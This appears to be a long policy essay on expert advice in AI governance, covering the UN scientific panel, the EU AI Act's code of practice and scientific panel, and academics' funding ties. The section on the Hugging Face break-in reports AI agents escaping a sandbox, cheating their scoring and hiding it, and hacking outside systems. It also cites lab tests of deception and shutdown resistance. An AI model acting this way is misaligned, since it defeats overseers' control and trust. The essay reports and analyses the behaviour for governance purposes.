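Neither Bengio nor the British government appears to have announced a third edition. The obvious occasion for one would be the next AI summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Bengio's team also seems to have published no key update since February 2026.

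## How does the UN scientific panel on AI work?

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for all its member states. He has less control there than over the International AI Safety Report, because 40 members from 37 countries have to agree on the text. Governments appoint the members but can't edit what they write. The panel has published a preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Critics object to parts of both and to how little the panel discloses about its members.

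### How the UN chose the members

UN member states agreed to create the panel in 2024, and the General Assembly adopted its terms by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked for one report a year, which should inform policymakers without telling them what to do. The panel may also publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, but its work does not cover military uses of AI. Members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments or employers.

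The UN took applications for five weeks in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. He had to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

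The United States had let the 2025 resolution pass, but it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Philippine news outlet Inquirer, the United States also complained that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies and that the selection had not been transparent.

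The charge of overreach is weak because the panel can't regulate anybody. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since the UN has published its selection criteria but has not explained how the reviewers weighed them.

Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. The UN lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a narrower job than running the bank but one that still ties him to a state-controlled company.

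On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

### Who employs them

The member list that the United Nations publishes gives a short biography of each person. Sorting the members by main employer gives the following:

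| Main employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | 25 | Bengio; Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics |
| Company | 7 | Staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank |
| Public research institute or programme | 4 | Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 | Ressa; Bilal Mateen of the health charity PATH |
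| Not stated | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello; Haitao Song |

Academics therefore have a clear majority, but more than seven members have commercial ties to AI. Among the university members, Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm and Vukosi Marivate co-founded the start-up Lelapa AI. Jian Wang, who directs a Chinese public laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Short biographies can't show whether these members still hold shares.

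The limit on nationalities also has less effect than it seems. Two members are listed under the United States, but at least five others, from countries including Senegal, Latvia and Italy, work mainly for American universities or companies.

### How it differs from the climate and biodiversity panels

The UN already had two well-known scientific panels when it created its AI panel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports on global warming, and a similar body, IPBES, reports on biodiversity. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries when the UN designed the AI panel, compares the three in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

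| | Climate panel (IPCC) | Biodiversity panel (IPBES) | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | All member governments | All member governments | The panel itself, led by its co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments | The panel's members |
| How long a report takes | Six to seven years | About three years | One year; under five months for the first |

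Governments also help define the questions that the climate and biodiversity panels examine, and they review the drafts. Their involvement slows the work, and Oweke notes that approval at the climate panel has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily disown it later. No government has approved anything the AI panel has written, so all of them are free to ignore its work.

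During negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and in nominating experts, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

Because the resolution did not specify how the panel should make its rules, the members had to work out their procedures while writing their first report. Oweke adds that governments had not wanted the UN's technology office to run the secretariat. Amandeep Gill, who heads that office, now coordinates the secretariat with help from other UN agencies. According to the panel, the secretariat supports its members without directing the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

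Governments keep one strong power over the panel, which is that they can reconsider its terms in 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the 2024 agreement that led to its creation.

### The preliminary report

At a General Assembly meeting in June, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio explained how the members worked. They divided into seven working groups, covering subjects from the science of AI to jobs, human rights and child safety. Any member could attend another group's meetings and read its drafts. The whole panel met weekly, and a smaller team of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions. Ressa later said the writing took about a month and a half.

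The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The other findings include:

- **Speed.** Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported that, by the panel's estimate, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months.
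- **Control.** Nobody can guarantee scientifically that AI agents will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence of agents that do not, according to Global Issues' *The science is here* (2026). In laboratory tests, some systems have deceived people and resisted being shut down.
- **Concentration.** The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. Countries that depend on foreign models may lose "practical control" over how those models work locally, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* quotes the panel.
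- **Benefits.** AI is speeding up the development of drugs and vaccines, but it is unclear whether gains in productivity will lead to wider economic growth.

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. Guterres, who was free to make recommendations, had presented the findings minutes earlier with the message "do not wait".

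### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got around the restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated the scoring system, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw and that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

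The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on the incident on 21 September. Its members relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the testing group METR and other research. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* and the accompanying press release distinguish what happened from what could follow.

| What happened | What could happen |
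|---|---|
| Agents found ways around network restrictions | More capable agents could find more loopholes |
| Agents cheated and tried to conceal it | Safeguards could stop working once agents understand them and plan around them |
| A failure at OpenAI harmed another company | A local failure could spread across national borders |
| People stopped the activity | People might not be able to stop more capable agents |

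The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its members noted the same split among experts over human extinction that the International AI Safety Report describes, and wrote that no reliable estimate exists.

The panel gave two explanations for the break-in. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that models are trained with rewards for good results. A model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). Better network security would have made the break-in harder but would not have removed the tendency to cheat.

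Evidence about what could happen is necessarily weaker than evidence about past events. One halted incident is not enough to establish how much harder future agents will be to stop, but similar break-ins by other companies' models suggest that OpenAI's agents were not an isolated case.

The panel also counts cases in which people still have a clear path to regaining control as loss of control, which makes the risk look closer than it does under the International AI Safety Report's definition. OpenAI arguably met the panel's definition for a few days in July, but the panel treated the incident only as a warning of one possible route to loss of control.

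The members again made no recommendations. They described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and having outsiders examine safety. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel blamed OpenAI's agents for the company's failings. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. In their view, the system did what it was built to do, and the obvious remedy is to hold the company liable. The panel discussed liability but stressed how hard it would be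 to prove causation and define reasonable care.

There is good evidence for the charge against the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation run. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who talk about "rogue" agents may end up making OpenAI's defence for it.

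Still, a court can hold OpenAI liable while engineers try to find out why the agents cheated. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent such behaviour but not the knowledge to do so. A judge would also need to know what OpenAI could have foreseen, and the panel's technical findings are relevant to that. The critics have a stronger point about priorities, because a minister who reads the brief might pay for more research on AI training when existing law already allows action.

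Tucker and his co-authors also object to the panel's language. Panel members explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a human-like mind, but they later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the good of the group. The critics are right that this attributes a motive. They also argue that the notes agents write while working reflect only what text is plausible given their training and inputs. But investigators can learn from such notes without believing in a mind behind them. For example, if an agent writes that it will hide something and then does, the note was a useful warning.

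### The definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related complaint about the preliminary report, comparing its definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and "are designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored the reference to design in its AI Act. The panel defines AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

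Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this wording and lose sight of the people responsible. He also thinks the wording reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk. That is doubtful, because the OECD had removed "human-defined" objectives from its definition three years earlier, and Bengio could not have imposed a definition on 39 colleagues.

There is also a reasonable case for not calling the objectives human-defined, because developers do not fully choose what a model learns to pursue. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, told the agents to break into Hugging Face. But people do decide how much autonomy a system gets, so the panel had less reason to leave design out of the definition. Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The definition has no legal force, so it will matter mainly if legislators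 adopt it.

### Procedures, interests and disagreement

When the General Assembly voted in February, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel still had not explained how it reached conclusions when its members disagreed.

Ressa, one of the co-chairs, called the report "the minimum we all agree on", even though it includes a note that no member endorses every point. The two statements can't both be literally true, and without published rules, outsiders can't tell how much agreement a finding needed.

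Ressa argued that consensus makes the panel cautious, because the most contested claims need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This partly answers the charge that the panel exaggerates catastrophic risk, since members would have had trouble agreeing on alarming claims. But consensus affects how strongly members word a finding more than how much space they give the subject, which Tucker and colleagues also asked about. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had chosen its themes for their relevance to policy, but he didn't explain how it ranked them.

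A security blogger also criticised the panel's reliance on company evidence. The flyingpenguin post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to three sources. Two are Anthropic pages, and a participant in Anthropic's security programme wrote the third. The claims may well be right, but these sources don't independently confirm them.

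The panel's funding is another source of suspicion. The General Assembly gave the panel no budget. It told Guterres to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, foundations and the private sector to donate, as long as the UN made the donations public. According to a United Nations transcript, when a journalist pointed out that the UN was about to run out of money, Guterres replied that he had no doubt funding could be found. The panel has since named its donors, but Tucker and colleagues could not find the amounts or conditions of their donations.

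Members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date after their appointment. The panel cites this duty, and members' service in a personal capacity, as its main protections against bias. Ressa told the Assembly that the members felt the pull of governments and industry but had "held the line". However, the UN has not published the members' declarations, and the resolution does not require members with a conflict of interest to step out of a discussion. Tucker and colleagues proposed publishing the declarations, creating a standing committee on conflicts of interest and separating the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

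The dispute sharpened four days after the Hugging Face brief came out, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that a donor influenced a finding. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, although the critics who wanted more about corporate liability might say it was too lenient.

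The UN's member list includes people who work for those companies' backers. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Under the panel's founding rules, both could help assess the companies their employers had invested in, provided they had disclosed the connection to the UN.

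## What do independent experts do under the EU AI Act?

Outside scientists have a more formal role under the EU AI Act than on the UN panel, because the Act is binding law, but they cannot give companies orders. Thirteen experts, most of them academics, wrote the Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Since June 2026, a separate panel of 60 has advised the officials who enforce those rules.

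The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models may pose systemic risks must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

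### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act sets out these duties in a few paragraphs and leaves the detail to a code of practice. In summer 2024 the AI Office invited people to help write the code, and on 30 September it named 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. In choosing them, it looked for expertise, independence, and a balance of gender and nationality.

| Working group | Chairs |
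|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, who runs a research institute in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna |
| Technical ways to reduce those risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Stanford |

The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, who was also a lead writer of the California report, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

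About 1,000 participants joined the working groups, including AI companies, academics, publishers and campaign groups. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each in writing and at online meetings. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. The chairs missed the deadline of 2 May 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the final text came out on 10 July.

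The chairs decided the wording, much as Bengio does for the International AI Safety Report. But companies do not have to sign the code, so a text that none of them accepted would have had little effect. This gave the companies a lot of bargaining power, even though they had no vote.

Three of the four groups worked on what became a single chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter had 16 commitments in the third draft and 10 in the final version. A company that signs must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and assess each model before release. It must also let qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. This is stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a company state that no outsiders took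 part.

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example. That seems to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if the Act applies to models still being tested.

### How discrimination moved down the list

The drafters repeatedly changed the list of risks that every signatory has to assess. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies only had to consider.

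A legal argument for the change was that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, whereas an employer can discriminate with a fairly simple program. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making optional something the law required.

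The final text is a compromise. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, so the four named risks will probably get most of the attention. This is essentially the dispute that Tucker and colleagues had with the UN panel, but here the outcome affects what companies have to do.

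### Company influence and overreach

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the separate workshops gave AI companies privileged access. They said other participants could often do little more than vote on one another's questions in crowded online meetings. The Act partly explains the difference, because it says the AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while academics and campaigners may "support the process". The drafters also had a practical reason for the workshops, since they needed to know what companies could do. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change to the code came from technical advice or from pressure.

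The companies complained that the code was too demanding. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and Meta refused to sign. The drafters told both sides that they had to follow the Act. Since the first draft, their listed principles had included alignment with the Act and measures proportionate to the risk and to the size of the company.

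OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed the code, though Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

Meta's refusal to sign the code does not prove that it went too far, since Meta's main rivals signed it, though they might also have signed a weak code. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three non-profits and a group of researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

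### The Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the Act creates the Scientific Panel, and the Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 sets its rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts in the year before the Commission's own powers began. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

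The ban on jobs and compromising contracts with AI providers is stricter than anything the UN requires. It applies only during a member's term, so Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, could join. The ban doesn't mention shares, but members must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close family.

Companies advise through a separate Advisory Forum, which also includes academics and campaign groups. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the forum advises on broader questions such as technical standards, while the panel focuses on general-purpose models.

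The regulation also requires at least four-fifths of the panel to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, provided suitable candidates apply. On the list published by the European Commission, 49 of the 60 members come from these countries, one more than the minimum, and all 27 EU countries have at least one member. The 11 members from elsewhere include two Americans, two Canadians (one of them Bengio), two Britons and one Chinese scientist.

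These quotas cover nationality but not employer. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish but works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Two of his current colleagues there and two former members of the centre are also on the panel, according to the University of Cambridge. All five have different EU nationalities. The UN panel's limit of two people per affiliation would have prevented at least some of this overlap. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is a Belgian who has led The Future Society, one of the non-profits behind the red-lines call.

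Five of the 13 people who led the drafting of the code also sit on the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. They know the text well, but they may be less likely than newcomers to notice its faults.

The panel is much less independent of the Commission than it is of companies. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house science service run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

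One panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The Commission still listed him as a panel member on 5 November 2026. The ban on company ties doesn't cover his adviser role, because the AI Office doesn't sell AI. His two roles mean that one of the 60 people who can send the office a warning also helps it judge the models.

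### A qualified alert, step by step

A qualified alert is the strongest tool the panel has. The implementing regulation and Article 90 of the Act set out the procedure:

1. **Proposal.** Members can start preparing an alert at any time. If at least three of them ask, the chair may arrange a hearing to collect evidence, and its conclusions become public.
2. **Grounds.** The panel needs reason to suspect one of two things. Either the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground would catch a powerful model whose maker had not told the Commission about it.
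3. **Vote.** A simple majority of the members must agree, which means at least 31 of the 60.
4. **Text.** The alert must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company, according to the copy of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. The panel sends it through a secure channel and can later correct or withdraw it.
5. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until it has the answer, so in practice a decision may take longer.
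6. **Action.** If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission can demand documents from the company or evaluate the model itself, and it may appoint panel members to do the evaluation. It can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk, which makes the extra duties apply. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

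The AI Office can also close an alert without acting on it. The European Commission's regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information, but not when it closes an alert.

No qualified alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The panel could have issued one that wasn't made public, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention publishing its alerts.

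Alerts also matter less than they would have a year earlier. Before August 2026, when the Commission had few formal powers, an alert would have given it a reason to look into a model. Now it can investigate on its own initiative. An alert still forces the office to make a decision, and it would be awkward to close one that most of the panel had backed.

### After the break-ins

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They discussed that year's loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor how models behave, and recursive self-improvement.

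Afterwards the panel contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The office could not have compelled an answer six months earlier. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

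It isn't clear whether the Act covers testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the Act's application to the Hugging Face break-in was unclear, because the Act generally exempts such testing. But Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the Act covers the whole life of a model, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still treated the question as open. If the exemption does apply, the Act has the same gap as a law that regulates only the uses of AI, and the panel can do little except point it out.

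The panel first met in person on 23 November, in Brussels. Members discussed what their first work should cover on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons, and loss of control. They could also suggest other topics, which they will discuss with the AI Office. Almost six months after their appointment, they were still planning most of their work. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are their main visible contribution so far.

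### Staff to act on the advice

The Commission also needs staff who can act on what the panel tells it. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the enforcement powers began on 2 August. The New York Times reported about 40 people in the safety unit in late September. The sources may be counting slightly different things, but there is no sign of much growth since 2 August.

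The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people in total at the start of August, Politis reported. The Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

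Even the 40 posts are uncertain. They depend on the 2027 budget, and the first contracts last only a year, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The office has also had to compete with its British counterpart, whose starting budget was more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

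Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. More staff would help, but the new posts are open only to EU citizens. The panel is one of the few ways the office can draw on people like Bengio or Brundage, and they can give it only part of their time.

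## How independent are academic experts on AI?

Most of the well-known academics in the debate over AI risk have had some tie to a company, government or foundation with an interest in the outcome. This is true of both those who warn of catastrophe and those who think the warnings are exaggerated. It is much harder to find out whether these ties change what they say.

### Company money in computer science

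The best-known attempt to count academics' company ties is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert recruitment of friendly scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the career information each had published for ties to 14 big technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

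| Tie to at least one of the 14 companies | Professors | Share of those they could classify | Share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant or award | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Grant, award, PhD or postdoctoral funding, or a job | 125 | 84% | 47% |

The headline figures of 52% and 84% are probably too high because they leave out the many professors who publish too little about their funding to be classified. The researchers could count a professor as funded from one line about a Google award, but they needed something close to a full CV to rule out a tie. At least 47% of the professors had received money from one of the companies at some point. If everyone the researchers couldn't classify also had a tie, the figure would be 91%.

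The wider measure counts a student internship from twenty years ago the same as a current consultancy. It also covers people on both sides of the debate. The 14 companies include Element AI, a Montreal start-up that Yoshua Bengio co-founded, so he would count as having an industry tie. Abdalla and Abdalla think repeated contact with a company's way of seeing a problem makes people more likely to adopt it, but they don't claim that an old fellowship consciously biases anyone.

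The rates were higher among the 49 professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 they could classify, 32 had some tie. They also found 17 opinion pieces on the social effects of AI in the journals Nature and Science, and 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies.

This evidence is from 2020, before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed, and covers four rich universities whose funding may not be typical. More recent figures measure how much research companies do themselves, not how many professors they pay. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

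Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't test whether funded professors reach different conclusions. Their argument relies on the history of tobacco, where companies influenced science mainly by choosing which questions to pay for. By 1986 the industry's research council had spent more than $130 million on independent research. Much of it was good science, but most had nothing to do with the harm from smoking, and the lawyers who controlled the money refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. A professor with a technology company's grant could likewise do honest work and never study the company's product. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies have motives similar to those of the tobacco companies, which came out only through lawsuits.

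Companies can also use academic work without the academic doing anything wrong. Eric Schmidt of Google once cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding.

### Hinton, LeCun and Li

Geoffrey Hinton worked part-time at Google for ten years while remaining affiliated with the University of Toronto. He left in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. His explanation suggests that a company job can make even a famous scientist more careful about what he says, without anyone ordering him to keep quiet.

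Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and kept his professorship at New York University. He argued that fears of extinction from AI were overblown and that companies should release their models for anyone to download. Both views suited Meta, which was releasing its own models this way. He left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs and still dismisses the warnings, so his Meta salary was probably not the reason for his opinion. But regulation could affect his new company, and he has a commercial reason to say that language models will never match human intelligence, because AMI Labs is pursuing a different approach. He said the same at Meta, though, while the company was spending heavily on language models.

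Hinton and LeCun each spent about a decade at a big technology company while holding a university post, and they came to opposite conclusions about the risk of human extinction from AI. A scientist's work for a company is therefore a poor guide to their opinions. A conflict of interest can still affect how strongly someone words an opinion, or which subjects they avoid.

The 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its authors. Fei-Fei Li had co-founded World Labs, Ion Stoica of Berkeley had co-founded Databricks and Anyscale, and Percy Liang of Stanford and Gaël Varoquaux of Inria had also co-founded AI companies. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president for AI research. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it didn't name the authors or the companies. In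 *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and his co-authors therefore still regard the conflicts as undisclosed.

Anyone who looked up the authors could have found these jobs. But a legislator who read the article would have seen professors asking for strong evidence before any far-reaching regulation, without knowing that some of them ran businesses it might affect. This doesn't make the argument wrong. The other twelve authors, including Arvind Narayanan, signed the same text, and Casper's group reported no such ties for them.

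### Money from foundations

Academics who worry about catastrophic risk often get money from foundations that share the worry. Bengio started the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build safer AI away from commercial pressure. By then it had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025).

Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and warned the US Senate about loss of control two years before LawZero existed, so its donors probably chose him for opinions he already held. Tobacco companies similarly looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, then paid for and publicised their work. Foundations that fear AI can make academics who share their fears more prominent, just as companies can with academics who don't. A researcher who came to think the danger was small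 might also struggle to renew a grant from such a foundation.

A company that funds researchers loses revenue if governments restrict its models, while a foundation that funds them and campaigns for restrictions usually gains nothing financially. The foundation's bias comes from its beliefs and can be just as strong as a financial one.

But some philanthropic money comes from people who have invested in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were both early investors in Anthropic. Ahmed made a similar point about the UN panel's donors. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to a guide to safety funders on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience. An academic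 with a grant from the foundation would have no contract with OpenAI, but the foundation's wealth depends largely on how well OpenAI does.

People who criticize others' funding also have funders. Tucker and colleagues questioned the UN panel's funding from the Omidyar Network Fund in an article on the website Tech Policy Press, which disclosed beneath the article that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

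### Bengio's overlapping posts

Bengio holds more public advisory posts on AI than almost any other scientist, and organisations he founded have received public money in connection with two of those posts. Peter Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, described the British part of this in November 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The British government gives Mila, Bengio's Quebec institute, a £200,000 contract for the International AI Safety Report |
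| May 2025 | It awards Mila another £720,000 for the 2026 edition |
| July 2025 | Bengio joins the advisory board of the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's research fund |
| February 2026 | The project announces its first 60 grants, one of them to LawZero |

The UK government awarded both contracts without competition, citing only "technical reasons" for the first. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice from Britain's science department, explains the second more fully. The report needed writers, designers and proofreaders, and the department wanted them to answer to Bengio as chair. Hiring them through his own institute was the simplest way to arrange that.

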